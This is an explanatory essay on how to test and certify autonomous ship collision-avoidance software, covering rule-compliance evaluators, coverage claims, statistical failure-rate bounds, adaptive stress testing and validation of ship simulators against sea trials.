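Some crews regularly give way when COLREG requires them to stand on. An officer on the Stena Carisma, a ferry that ran between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn at more than 30 knots, told Porathe that they kept clear of "everything that moves" because the ship was so fast and manoeuvrable. Ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør have a similar custom. Woerner and colleagues also describe a "Law of Gross Tonnage", under which small craft generally keep out of the way of large ships regardless of the rules.

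An evaluator that follows rule 17 would penalise an autonomous ferry for turning early, although human ferry crews do the same. Yet if the ferry held its course, it might surprise other crews who expected it to turn. Woerner and colleagues think that autonomous ships must meet local expectations, and their evaluator has settings that can be adjusted to reflect them. Porathe suggests deriving limits for "early" and "substantial" action from AIS records of the area.

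AIS data could help set a realistic passing distance for a narrow strait, but it shows what crews do, including what they do wrong. If most ships in the strait pass too close to each other, an evaluator based on their tracks will accept those distances. Besides, a certifier can hardly reward software for breaking a clear rule.

It would be safer to build local custom into the behaviour of the target ships. Some simulated ferries would give way when they should stand on, and some small boats would keep clear of a larger ship that should be avoiding them. The own ship would then have to obey COLREG while dealing with target ships that follow local custom. Where custom only adds a precaution, such as slowing down near a ferry berth, the evaluator can require it directly, because rule 2 already calls for the precautions of ordinary seamanship.

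### Seamanship and thresholds

Many navigators would object that these numbers replace seamanship with a convention. A turn of 29 degrees is not unsafe just because an evaluator expects 30, and a ship that makes the full turn may still have misread the situation. Porathe opposes writing such numbers into COLREG. A regulation with a distance and a time for every circumstance would be very long and still incomplete, and it would become outdated as ships and training changed.

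But Porathe also says that collision avoidance algorithms have to be precise. The software will contain thresholds whether or not the evaluator uses them, and others can find the faults in a threshold if the test is published. Woerner and colleagues, for example, printed their procedure for penalising turns that are too small. Its default settings give 30 degrees as the size of an apparent turn, but a give-way ship that turns 13 degrees without slowing loses nothing for the size of its manoeuvre, while one that turns 11 degrees loses about two-thirds of its compliance score. One branch of the procedure can never run, which suggests a slip in the logic. Anyone with the paper can spot the problem and correct it, whereas a similar inconsistency in an examiner's private judgement could go unnoticed for years.

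This defence works only if certifiers publish the thresholds and someone checks them against good seamanship. The public accounts of type approvals so far include no thresholds. Pedersen and colleagues plan to adjust theirs using AIS data, accident studies and interviews with experienced navigators. Certifiers could check thresholds more directly by showing officers a sample of simulated tracks, without the scores, and asking which manoeuvres they would accept. Where most officers' judgements differ from the evaluator's scores, its thresholds need to change. A certifier should be wary of any precise score for a track on which the officers disagree among themselves.

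## How much testing is enough

Once a program can grade encounters, a developer can run a million of them, so someone has to decide how many are enough. Neither the MASS Code nor DNV's overview of its approval process sets a number. An applicant can argue that the tests achieved good coverage, but engineers use "coverage" for several different claims, some much easier to support than others.

### Four claims called coverage

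| Claim | What the testers did | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule came up | Ran at least one encounter for each COLREG duty | The software has a working response to each duty, at least in those cases |
| The runs fill the parameter space | Spread runs over the possible angles, speeds and weather | There is no large region of failures, if neighbouring cases behave alike |
| A search found no failure | Let a program steer the tests towards trouble | Failures are hard to find for that program in the time it had |
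| The failure rate is below a limit | Drew runs at random, in the proportions found in service | Failures in service are rarer than a stated figure, at a stated confidence |

DNV's 55 standard encounters support the claim about rules because they can expose a duty, or combination of duties, that the programmers forgot. But like the dozen hand-made cases in much published research, they are too few to rule out occasional failures.

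Research on road vehicles makes similar distinctions. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) separates requirements coverage from situation coverage. Requirements coverage concerns criteria for acceptable behaviour. Situation coverage records which situations the tests produced and how often each occurred, so it at least shows which ones are missing.

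Software can satisfy one of the four claims without satisfying another. Suppose a ferry's software fails only when two ships approach at particular speeds, which happens once in a million real encounters. A program that searches for failures by controlling the simulated ships might find this one within an hour, even though it would rarely occur in service. Other software might pass a weak search and then fail every month.

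### The cost of trying everything

The simplest way to fill the parameter space is with a grid, in which testers choose several values for each parameter and run every combination. Eight parameters with ten values each require 10⁸ (100 million) runs. At one second per run, a single computer would take about three years.

A thousand computers could simulate all 100 million encounters in 28 hours, so a well-funded developer might manage it. But another target ship adds at least four parameters: two for its starting position, one for its course and one for its speed. This multiplies the number of runs by 10,000, which would take the same computers about 32 years. Hardware-in-the-loop tests are infeasible even with eight parameters, because they run in real time, and 100 million encounters of 20 minutes each would take 3,800 years.

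The grid would still be coarse. Ten speeds from 2 to 20 knots are 2 knots apart, but in the crossing worked out earlier, a one-knot difference determined whether a small turn helped or did harm. A grid also repeats values, so if only two of the eight parameters affect a failure, the 100 million runs cover just 100 combinations of those two, a million times each.

Latin hypercube sampling avoids repeating parameter values. For 1,000 runs, it divides each parameter's range into 1,000 slices and uses every slice once. Combinatorial testing saves runs by requiring only that every pair of values from different parameters occur together at least once. About 120 runs are enough for eight parameters with ten values each, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

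Testers can also group values into classes, such as speed bands or levels of road friction, and look for the smallest set of tests that meets their coverage constraints. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out this approach for cars. Like the grouping of similar ship encounters, it relies on the software behaving similarly within each class, and the tests may be too sparse to show whether it does.

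Testers can also measure coverage after the tests. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) illustrated how to assess whether data represent an operational design domain. It reused data from earlier aircraft simulations, which began about 55 seconds before the closest approach and were not designed to show coverage. A certifier could examine a ship developer's logs in the same way and ask for more runs in conditions the logs cover poorly.

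### What a clean record proves

Developers of autonomous vehicles often cite the number of miles their software has driven in simulation. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that no amount of mileage in random scenarios is enough, because so many scenarios are possible. That criticism is fair when developers report only the total. But random runs can support a limit on the failure rate, however many scenarios exist, if the testers know what population of scenarios the runs were drawn from.

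Let p be the chance that the software fails in an encounter. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is one per 1,000 encounters. A ferry that meets 20 ships a day has 7,300 encounters a year, so this record is still consistent with about seven failures a year.

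| Clean runs | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures allowed at 20 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 a year |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16 months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 14 years |
| 2.2 million | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 100 years |

The ferry would have to sail for 300 years to meet 2.2 million ships, but a computer that simulates one encounter a second needs only 25 days. If the simulator is accurate enough, its results can support claims about failures too rare for sea trials to measure.

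*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95% confidence means the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the true failure rate were above the limit. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution, which expresses what the assessor believed about the failure rate before the tests.

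Few assessors could defend a complete prior, but conservative Bayesian inference, the method that study uses, only requires them to state a partial belief, for example that they are 80% confident the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic result. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how others have applied such calculations to staged deployment, where each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next. A flag administration could use the same principle to extend a provisional certificate.

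A single failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to make the same claim. In practice, the developer will fix the software after a failure, which means the earlier runs tested a different program. Strictly, the count should then restart from zero.

Even then, a developer who repeats the whole campaign until one finishes without a failure may pass by luck. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and none of the corrections helps, each campaign of 3,000 new runs has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. After 14 campaigns, the developer is more likely than not to have had at least one that did. The certifier therefore needs to see the failed campaigns too.

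Medical researchers use the same 3/n rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and raises the question of how thorough the detection methods were. In ship tests, the evaluator detects the failures, and if it recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Tests in the right proportions

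The limit applies only to encounters like those in the sample. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) uses the example of a program that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show how much the mix of tests matters. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures measures 86%. With three dogs to every four cats, Wiesbrock's figure for Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers get a different result because they used the wrong proportions, even though they graded every picture correctly.

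Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to a description of the operational design domain. In an example about automatic trains, the modeller specifies how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of their combinations. For a ship, AIS records could supply the frequencies for vessels that carry a transmitter.

Testers often prefer to simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in service, and they can correct for this with importance weights. An encounter's weight is its probability in service divided by its probability in the tests. Suppose 1% of a ferry's encounters are dangerous, but testers make them half of 10,000 runs. A failure in a dangerous encounter then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 50 of the 5,000 dangerous runs fail and all other runs succeed, the estimated failure rate in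 service is 50 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 10,000.

That figure looks better than the evidence justifies. The 5,000 clean runs of ordinary encounters only show that their failure rate is below 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000. Since ordinary encounters make up 99% of the traffic, they could cause nearly six times as many failures as the difficult ones. Concentrating on dangerous encounters is a good way to find faults, but demonstrating a low overall failure rate also takes a very large number of ordinary runs.

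The proportions of different scenarios change when a ship moves to another route or the seasons change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much testing a failure-free record in one setting can replace in another. In its example, a car has driven without failure in winter, when 14% of scenarios are adverse, and now has to drive in summer, when 9% are. Although the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

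The ratio depends on the beliefs assumed in the example, so it is not a conversion rate for ships. Beyond some point, more winter driving also adds little confidence about the summer. When Britain accepted Norway's certification of Reach Remote 1, the two authorities' rules were closely matched. That does not show that the two countries' traffic is equally similar, which would matter more for a ship whose software chose its own manoeuvres.

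### Letting a model choose the next run

Developers can fill the parameter space with fewer runs if earlier results determine where to test next. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness scores of untested cases and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The method works as follows:

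1. The testers choose the parameters to vary, such as the target ship's speed and bearing, and write the requirements in signal temporal logic.
2. A program simulates some cases and calculates their robustness scores.
3. It fits the Gaussian process to these scores.
4. It chooses a new case where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high.
5. It simulates that case and updates the model.
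6. It stops when a run violates a requirement, or when the model reaches the desired confidence over the whole parameter space.

The model assumes that similar cases have similar scores. In a common version, the covariance between the scores of two cases x and x′ is

s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the typical size of the variation and ℓ, the length scale, determines how far one result informs its neighbours.

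In an invented example, the only parameter is bearing, and the score is the margin in nautical miles above a minimum passing distance. The model uses s = 0.3 nautical miles, ℓ = 10 degrees and an expected score of zero before any tests. Runs at bearings of 40 and 60 degrees score 0.30 and 0.20. For 50 degrees, the model predicts 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Two standard deviations below that prediction is −0.09, which would be a failure, so the program tests 50 degrees next.

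If that run scores 0.25, the prediction becomes 0.29 for 45 degrees and 0.22 for 55 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 0.04. After only three runs, failure looks very unlikely anywhere between 40 and 60 degrees.

Torben and colleagues applied the method to a collision avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel, with requirements for safe distance, COLREG compliance and completing the mission. They report that it verified the system in a feasible time. It also exposed failures that would have been difficult to find by hand or by brute force. However, the method's advantage shrinks as testers add parameters, because each run gives information only about cases that are close to it in every parameter. If each of eight parameters spans five length scales, the space contains about 390,000 such neighbourhoods.

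### A planner that changes sides

A more serious problem is that navigation software makes choices, which can change abruptly. Suppose that in the example, the software turns to starboard for target bearings below 53 degrees and to port for bearings above 56. In between, both turns look almost equally good, so small changes in the measured position make the software switch between them until it is too late for either, and at 55 degrees the true score is −0.3.

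After three runs, the model predicts a score of 0.22 at the point where the software fails, so the actual score is 13 standard deviations below the prediction. The program would stop and report that the requirement holds. Estimating the length scale from the results would not help, because three similar scores suggest that the software behaves smoothly.

The direction of the turn can warn testers of failures when the scores do not. The own ship turned to starboard at 50 degrees and to port at 60, so the direction must switch somewhere in between. Testers can run the midpoint, see which way the ship turns, and repeat this in the half that contains the switch. Ten runs narrow the gap from 10 degrees to about a hundredth of a degree, and at least one will probably fall in the band of failures. With eight parameters, the switch is a surface instead of a point, so testers would have to follow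 it in many directions, but they would at least know where to look.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that passing a critical test generally does not imply passing less critical ones, and lists "irrational safety failures" among its test results. Testers therefore cannot assume that a system will handle mild encounters because it passed the worst ones.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes a hybrid of the spatial and statistical approaches. Each passed test is treated as a pass for the region around it, and a vehicle with enough passes is certified to avoid collisions in a stated proportion of situations. This method has the same difficulty, because a narrow band of failures inside one of those regions would be counted as safe.

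### Target ships that steer for a collision

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures directly. A program controls disturbances such as sensor noise or the movements of other ships, and learns by trial and error which ones make the system fail. Researchers first used it in 2015 on a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft. In the usual version, the program gets the following rewards:

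| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | Zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | Minus the distance by which it missed one |
| Any other step | The logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance |

The logarithm is close to zero for likely disturbances and strongly negative for unlikely ones. The program therefore gets the best total by finding a failure that could easily happen.

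Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues at the Norwegian university NTNU, DNV and the research institute SINTEF adapted the method to ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Their simulator has separate modules for the hull, engine, rudder, autopilot and collision avoidance, which exchange data at fixed times. Suppliers can provide a module without revealing its code, and testers can replace one collision avoidance system with another. This would suit a classification society that has to test products from competing companies.

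The own ship meets two target ships that have no collision avoidance of their own. DNV's traffic generator supplied 100 starting situations. From 250 seconds into a run, the program can give each target up to five new waypoints, each changing its direction by at most 30 degrees. The program receives a reward of zero for a collision and, for a miss, a penalty that grows with the final distance. During the run, it is also rewarded for choosing headings that would intercept the own ship and penalized for changing a target's direction abruptly.

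The collision avoidance system under test was deliberately simple. It can respond to only one target at a time, the one that poses the greatest risk, and it does so by slowing down and turning to starboard by a fixed angle. Sitorus and colleagues trained the search with three learning algorithms, five times each, and counted how many of the 100 situations ended in a collision between the own ship and a target.

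| Learning algorithm | Collisions in first training run | Average of five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-PPO, which remembers earlier observations | 68 | 66.8 | 64–69 |
| PPO, without memory | 58 | 65.2 | 58–71 |
| SAC, without memory | 54 | 51.8 | 43–57 |

Over five runs, the difference between R-PPO, which has memory, and PPO, which does not, was only 1.6 collisions, well within the variation between runs. Memory should help because much of what happens inside the modules is hidden, and the first run seemed to confirm this, with 68 collisions against 58. The results with memory were also more consistent. Each training run took about five to seven days on average on 64 processor cores, which explains why there were only five.

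A score of 68 means that the program found a way to cause a collision from 68 of the starting situations, not that the system would fail in 68% of real encounters. The program had trained on these same situations, so the score doesn't show how well the search would work on new ones. Sitorus and colleagues compared the algorithms with one another but not with randomly chosen waypoints, so it is unclear how many of the collisions required a clever search.

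When the system was changed to turn to port instead of starboard, the trained search now caused only 19 collisions in 100 situations. The modified system still had its main weakness, responding to only one target at a time, but the search had learned to exploit turns to starboard. After further training on both versions, the search caused collisions in 55% of situations with each.

A developer who used an old search on updated software could mistake such a drop for an improvement. Certifiers should therefore ask for a newly trained search after any update that changes how the ship manoeuvres. They should also ask what the search was able to do. An earlier version of the method, which controlled only one target ship, found near-collisions but no collisions. In some of the 100 situations, the targets were too slow or too far away to reach the own ship, so the lack of a collision did not show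 that the software had avoided one.

### Are such target ships realistic?

The limits on waypoints and the penalty for abrupt changes keep the target ships moving forward on fairly smooth, physically plausible tracks. But few crews would steer smoothly towards another ship for several miles, and two crews are even less likely to do so at once. Sitorus and colleagues report no comparison with recorded traffic. Their penalty uses a bell curve centred on no change of direction rather than an estimate of how likely real crews are to make each manoeuvre, so the search cannot show which failure is most likely at sea.

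Unrealistic target ships can still reveal a real fault. In this experiment, they repeatedly exploited the system's inability to deal with two ships at once, a fault that two ordinary ships could trigger by accident. But Sitorus and colleagues knew about this weakness before they began, so the experiment shows that the search can exploit a known flaw in simple software, not how well it would find unknown flaws in a commercial product.

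Before counting a collision against the software, testers should check whether any manoeuvre could have prevented it. They can replay the run and try other turns and speed changes for the ship under test. If the collision was avoidable, a navigator can judge whether the other vessel's track resembles anything crews do through inattention, misunderstanding or local custom.

Tests can also be too easy if all the simulated ships follow the rules. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues built simulated ships that obey the collision regulations on the open sea, and tested 4,049 critical scenarios. When all the ships followed the model, none collided, and about 97% reached their goals. In such traffic, the other ships may prevent collisions that the software's mistakes would otherwise cause. A sensible campaign would include target ships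 that follow the rules, ships that break them in ways seen in traffic records, and ships that try to collide, and report the results for each type separately. Only runs that mix these types in realistic proportions can support a limit on the failure rate.

### What a human tester adds

In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues at DNV (2025) consider how the people who run such campaigns come to trust a system. They argue from earlier research and did not run an experiment. They expect programs to generate, run and grade most tests, while a human tester sets up the process, examines the overall results and checks individual cases. The tester would also try encounters suggested by past accidents or by weaknesses already seen in the system.

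Through testing, the tester forms a mental model of what the system can do, where its limits are and how it makes decisions. Vasanthan and colleagues argue that this understanding, together with the automated results, should be enough for an informed assessment. They also think testers take on some of the responsibility navigators used to have, and need better tools and methods.

Spot checks by experienced testers can catch things that an evaluator misses, such as a legal manoeuvre that would alarm another crew, but on their own they are weak evidence about a large campaign. Suppose the evaluator passes 20,000 runs, and a tester reviews 60 of them at random and agrees with every grade. By the 3/n rule, up to 5% of the grades (1,000) could still be wrong. Checking runs that barely passed would probably find more errors but would not give an error rate for the whole campaign.

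A tester's confidence may not match the system's reliability. Watching hundreds of successful runs could make anyone confident, even if all of them were easy. Researchers could check this by asking testers to predict the result of each new encounter before they see it. If their predictions are no better than those of someone who has never seen the system, their mental model adds little to the automated scores.

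### Conditions nobody listed

All these methods start from a list of things that can vary. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that testing a whole system requires a set of parameters that accurately describes the system, its environment, its tasks and its expected behaviour. Vasanthan and colleagues note that an autonomous system's abilities are limited to what its developers know. If the same people write the list of test parameters, they may leave out the same conditions they forgot when they wrote the software.

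When a tug tows a barge on a long line, software that detects two separate vessels may treat the gap between them as a safe route. If the simulator has no tow lines, even 100 million runs will not include one, and the testers could still report that they covered every parameter.

The statistical limit also doesn't account for situations the simulator leaves out. Suppose one encounter in 500 involves a tow, the software fails in all of them, and the simulator never includes one. The software could pass 3,000 simulated runs without a fault, which would give a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 encounters, but its true failure rate in service would be at least twice that. A ferry with 20 encounters a day would have about 15 such failures a year.

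Wiesbrock proposes a "uniformity hypothesis" as a criterion for when to stop refining the description of the domain. In software testing, this term usually means that a system behaves alike for all inputs in the same category. Testers can look for violations by comparing runs that have the same listed parameters. If only one of two such runs fails, something not on the list must have caused the difference, perhaps random sensor errors or the order in which messages arrived. This comparison can reveal a missing parameter only if that parameter varies in the simulator.

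At sea, the ferry meets the unlisted conditions as often as they actually occur. It encounters about 3,650 ships in six months. If a supervising crew never has to intervene in that time, the 3/n upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,200 encounters, including those with tows. This assumes that the traffic stays the same and that the crew would have noticed every failure.

The crew can also record each circumstance that the simulator lacks. Dividing the number of circumstances seen exactly once by the number of encounters gives a standard estimate of the chance that the next encounter will bring a new one. If the crew records 12 circumstances once each in 3,650 encounters, the estimated chance is about 1 in 300. The estimate leaves out anything the crew did not recognise as unusual.

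## Showing that the simulator can be trusted

A simulator can include all the relevant objects and still model their behaviour incorrectly. If the simulated ship turns more sharply than the real one, software that starts turns too late can pass its tests and then cause a collision at sea. Passing simulated tests is therefore evidence that the real ship is safe only if the simulator would have revealed such failures.

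A simulator that misses some failures raises the 3/n limit, just as an evaluator that misses them does. If it reproduces only one in five of the failures that would happen at sea, the limit is five times as high. Measuring this share directly would require a full list of the software's failures, which nobody has, so engineers compare the simulator's parts with reality.

### What the simulator has to get right

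| Part of the simulation | An error that would hide a failure | How to check it | How well the check works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull and engine response | The ship turns or stops too quickly | Repeat standard manoeuvres at sea | Well in calm water, less well in waves |
| Sensors | Radar always detects a wooden boat | Record a real scene and simulate the same one | Only for the scenes recorded |
| Weather | Waves slow the ship but never turn it | Wave-tank tests, and trials with measured wind and waves | Moderately, since the exact conditions in a trial are hard to measure |
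| Other ships | Every crew reacts in time | Compare simulated tracks with AIS records | Well for common behaviour, poorly for rare mistakes |
| Communication delay | Commands from shore arrive at once | Time the messages on the real link | Well for normal delays, poorly for rare interruptions |

Engineers have worked longest on simulating the hull, but good methods for validating those simulations came late. SINTEF's *State of the art document on Validation of simulation models*, first circulated in 2014, concluded that nobody in the maritime simulation community had given a good description of how to validate a ship-handling model. *Validation of ship manoeuvring simulation models* (Gavrilin, 2017) states that a model typically counted as validated if one or a few pilots found the simulated ship realistic.

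"Validation" can also refer to checks that involve no real ship. *Traceable Virtual Sea Trials in the Marine Robotics Unity Simulator* (2026) uses it for checks that simulated turns start from a steady speed, that the recorded signals agree with one another, and that the vessel responds as expected under international test procedures. These checks are useful, but a simulator could pass them all without matching any particular vessel.

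### How DNV and ABS decide how much checking is needed

DNV published a recommended practice for simulation models, DNV-RP-0513, in June 2021. According to DNV's *Assurance of simulation models* (2021), the process starts with the risk of using a model for a given purpose, which determines the confidence level the model must reach. DNV's *Accuracy and assurance in co-simulations* describes this as the risk that the model is "fooling the user", and gives the levels as follows:

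| Uncertainty about whether the model represents reality | Minor consequence | Significant | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 | Not trusted |

The consequence is what could happen if the function under test did not work as intended. For collision avoidance it could be catastrophic, so a model would need level 3 even at low uncertainty. At high uncertainty there is no level to aim for, which implies that the developer must first reduce the uncertainty or find other evidence. Uncertainty depends on factors such as the model's size and complexity, the accuracy of its input data, and how novel the design and the application are. A well-understood hull model may therefore have much lower uncertainty than a new camera model in the same simulator.

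Next, in supplier assurance, DNV assesses the maturity of the company that built the model and compares it with the required confidence level. The model then goes through qualification, verification and validation, each of which can catch a different kind of mistake. If the model's written description, called the "conceptual model", wrongly leaves out the way waves turn the ship, qualification should expose the omission. If the description is right but a programmer reverses the sign of the rudder force, verification should find the error. If the code matches the description but the rudder force is 20% too large, only validation against a real ship will reveal it.

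The practice covers models built from physical principles, and DNV has a separate practice for models derived from data. A simulator that combines a physical hull model with a sensor model trained on recordings would fall under both.

ABS published its own advice in November 2024. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024) scale the effort to a model's criticality, which combines the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence on that decision. A sample formula gives the influence as

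2R + 2 − S

where R is 0 if the results only inform people, 1 if they lead to a recommendation that a person considers, and 2 if a machine acts on them directly. S is 0 if there is no other evidence, 1 if there is some, and 2 if there is ample data from the actual or a similar system as well as credible results from another model. A total of 0 or 1 means low influence, 2 or 3 moderate, and 4 or more high.

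Suppose an official decides whether to approve a ship using a recommendation based on simulated encounters. With no other evidence, the influence is 2 + 2 − 0 = 4, which is high. Ample trial data and a second model reduce it to 2, which is moderate. But if a wrong decision could immediately endanger people, the criticality is high in both cases, and ABS strongly encourages a rigorous process.

ABS's category does not depend on the model's quality, whereas DNV's required level falls as the uncertainty falls. Suppliers therefore benefit under DNV's approach from using a well-understood model, but they also have a reason to understate the uncertainty. An independent assessor should check the rating under either scheme.

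Neither scheme sets a general limit on a simulator's error, so the developer has to define one for the intended use. If the evidence does not meet the agreed criteria, ABS allows the team to gather different evidence, revise the criteria, or accept the model with restrictions on its use. Revising the criteria may be sensible if they were unrealistic, but the assessor needs to see the original limit and the reason for changing it.

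### Comparing a simulated ship with a real one

Gunnerus, a research vessel owned by the Norwegian university NTNU, is a good example because engineers have both simulated it and measured it at full scale. Berg and Selvik (2017), in *Outcomes from a Study of Validation of Ship Specific Models*, report a zig-zag test from a four-year Norwegian project. In this test, the rudder goes 10 degrees to one side until the ship's heading has changed by 10 degrees, then 10 degrees to the other side. The ship keeps turning in the original direction for a few seconds, and this extra change in heading is called the overshoot.

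| Quantity | Simulated | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First overshoot angle | 6.5° | 7.5° | −13% |
| Second overshoot angle | 6.2° | 6.5° | −5% |
| First overshoot time | 5.6 s | 5.7 s | −2% |
| Second overshoot time | 6.0 s | 5.4 s | +11% |
| Half period | 27.2 s | 27.2 s | 0% |
| Full period | 50.6 s | 50.0 s | +1% |

Berg and Selvik conclude that the simulation "compares well" with the sea trial, but they give no acceptance criterion. An error of 13% in the first overshoot is only one degree, which would hardly matter in open water. Whether it matters in a narrow channel depends on how much room the software leaves.

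Simulations of larger turns by the same vessel were less reassuring. *Verifying and Validation of a Manoeuvring Model for NTNU's Research Vessel* compared measured turning circles with circles simulated by another program, SIMAN. The program underestimated the width of the circle and the advance, which is the distance a ship travels along its old course before it has turned 90 degrees. The error grew with the rudder angle, so it was largest in the hard turns that a ship would make in an emergency. SIMAN's developers designed it for conventional and offshore vessels, which do not include Gunnerus, a ship 28.9 metres long and 9.6 metres wide.

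A much more detailed calculation of the water flow around a different ship erred in the same direction. In *Regularized Machine Learning for System Identification of Ship Free-Running Manoeuvres* (2026), the simulated turning circles were smaller than those of a physical scale model, with differences of up to 11.5% to port and 9.8% to starboard.

Understating the ship's advance is dangerous because it makes the ship look more agile than it is. Suppose software starts a hard turn 420 metres from a breakwater. In the simulator, the ship's advance is 400 metres, so it clears the breakwater by 20 metres. If the simulated advance is 10% too short, the real one is 400/0.9, or about 444 metres, and the ship hits the breakwater. The opposite error would make the software fail a test it should have passed, which would delay the developer but harm nobody.

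An acceptance criterion should therefore be stricter about errors that make the ship look safer than it is. It should also depend on the margins in the test results. In the example, the simulator's error is 44 metres, so it can support a pass with a margin of 200 metres but not one with a margin of 20. An assessor could subtract the estimated error from the passing distance in every run and count only the runs that still pass.

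That requires a reliable estimate of the error, but sea trials themselves vary. In *Uncertainty of Sea Trials Results Used for Validation*, Gavrilin and Steen studied repeated turning circles by Gunnerus and found that the results could be highly uncertain even in fairly calm conditions. Crews normally carry out each standard trial only once, as Gavrilin points out, so nobody knows how much a second result would have differed. A simulation may therefore match a single trial to within 2% by chance. Gavrilin proposes estimating the variation by running the simulation many times with slightly different wind, waves and control settings. This is much cheaper than repeating the trial, but it relies on the model being tested.

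### Longer voyages and rougher water

Ordinary voyages provide far more data than dedicated trials. Mathioudakis, Papandreou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validation of a Physics-Based Ship Motion Prediction Model*, used several dozen voyages by Suzaku, an 83-metre container ship. They divided each voyage into two-minute tracks and compared them with a model's predictions. Their preferred error score, as a percentage, is the average over each track of

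100 × (|Δx|/L + |Δy|/L + |Δψ|/π + |Δu|/U + |Δv|/U + |Δr|/r_max)

Δ is the difference between prediction and reality, x and y give the position, ψ is the heading, u and v are the forward and sideways speeds, and r is the rate of turn. L is the length of the real track, U is the average speed along it, and r_max is this ship's maximum rate of turn, 1.8 degrees per second.

Mathioudakis and colleagues show two tracks in each of three categories. The "optimal" tracks scored 0.8% and 0.9%, the "satisfactory" tracks 1.7% and 2.3%, and the "sub-optimal" tracks 5.9% and 8.7%. The vast majority of all tracks were in the best two categories. But the paper gives no boundaries between the categories and no limit tied to a particular use, so the scores do not show whether the model is good enough to test collision avoidance.

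Two minutes is also short compared with an encounter, which may take 10 to 20 minutes. A constant heading error of 9 degrees adds 5 percentage points to the score. If that error lasted another ten minutes at 12 knots, the simulated ship would be about 0.3 nautical miles from the real one. Comparing whole encounters would be a harder test, because the model could not restart every two minutes.

The Suzaku model was least accurate at rudder angles of about 10 degrees, where it turned more than the real ship. Mathioudakis and colleagues report better predictions for large angles such as 35 degrees, but they compared their 35-degree turning circles with another model's, not with Suzaku's. Their model also leaves out any sideways push or turning effect from waves, so it might do well on a calm coastal voyage and badly when waves hit the ship from the side.

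Berg and Selvik found some evidence of this problem. Bad weather prevented calm-water trials of the offshore vessel Island Condor, so the team tested it in waves of 2.2 to 2.8 metres. The simulation differed more from the measurements than it did for the ships tested in calm water. The waves may not explain the whole increase, because the comparison is between different ships, but it would be unwise to assume that an error measured in calm water would be the same in a storm.

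### Sensors need separate evidence

A hull model calculates how water, wind, rudder and propeller move the ship. It does not calculate how radar reflects from a wet wooden boat, or how a grey hull looks to a camera against a grey sea. So even a perfect match between simulated and measured turning circles would be no evidence that the simulated radar and camera images are accurate.

One way around this is to leave out the images. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, at DNV and NTNU, built a simulator that adds errors to the true positions of the surrounding ships and passes the result to the collision avoidance system. By varying the errors, they can study how good the ship's situational awareness has to be. This tests the choice of manoeuvre efficiently, but someone still has to show that the real sensors make errors of the same size and kind.

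Whether errors occur independently or in clusters matters as much as their average rate. Suppose a camera takes one picture a second and misses a small boat in 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is one in ten billion. But if low sun causes the misses and lasts for several minutes, ten misses in a row are almost as common as one. A simulator that adds independent errors with the right average would almost never produce these dangerous runs of misses.

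Simulating the raw sensor data avoids that assumption but introduces others. *LiDAR Co-Simulation for Maritime Assistance System V&V* (Bathmann and Hahn, 2026) describes the sensor models in commercial bridge simulators as "black boxes" that a tester cannot inspect or replace. Few models of lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, are built for maritime use. Bathmann and Hahn connected such a model to the real vessel Sally as it passed through a lock in the port of Emden. The vessel's position controlled its virtual copy, and two virtual lidars on the lock measured the copy five times a second.

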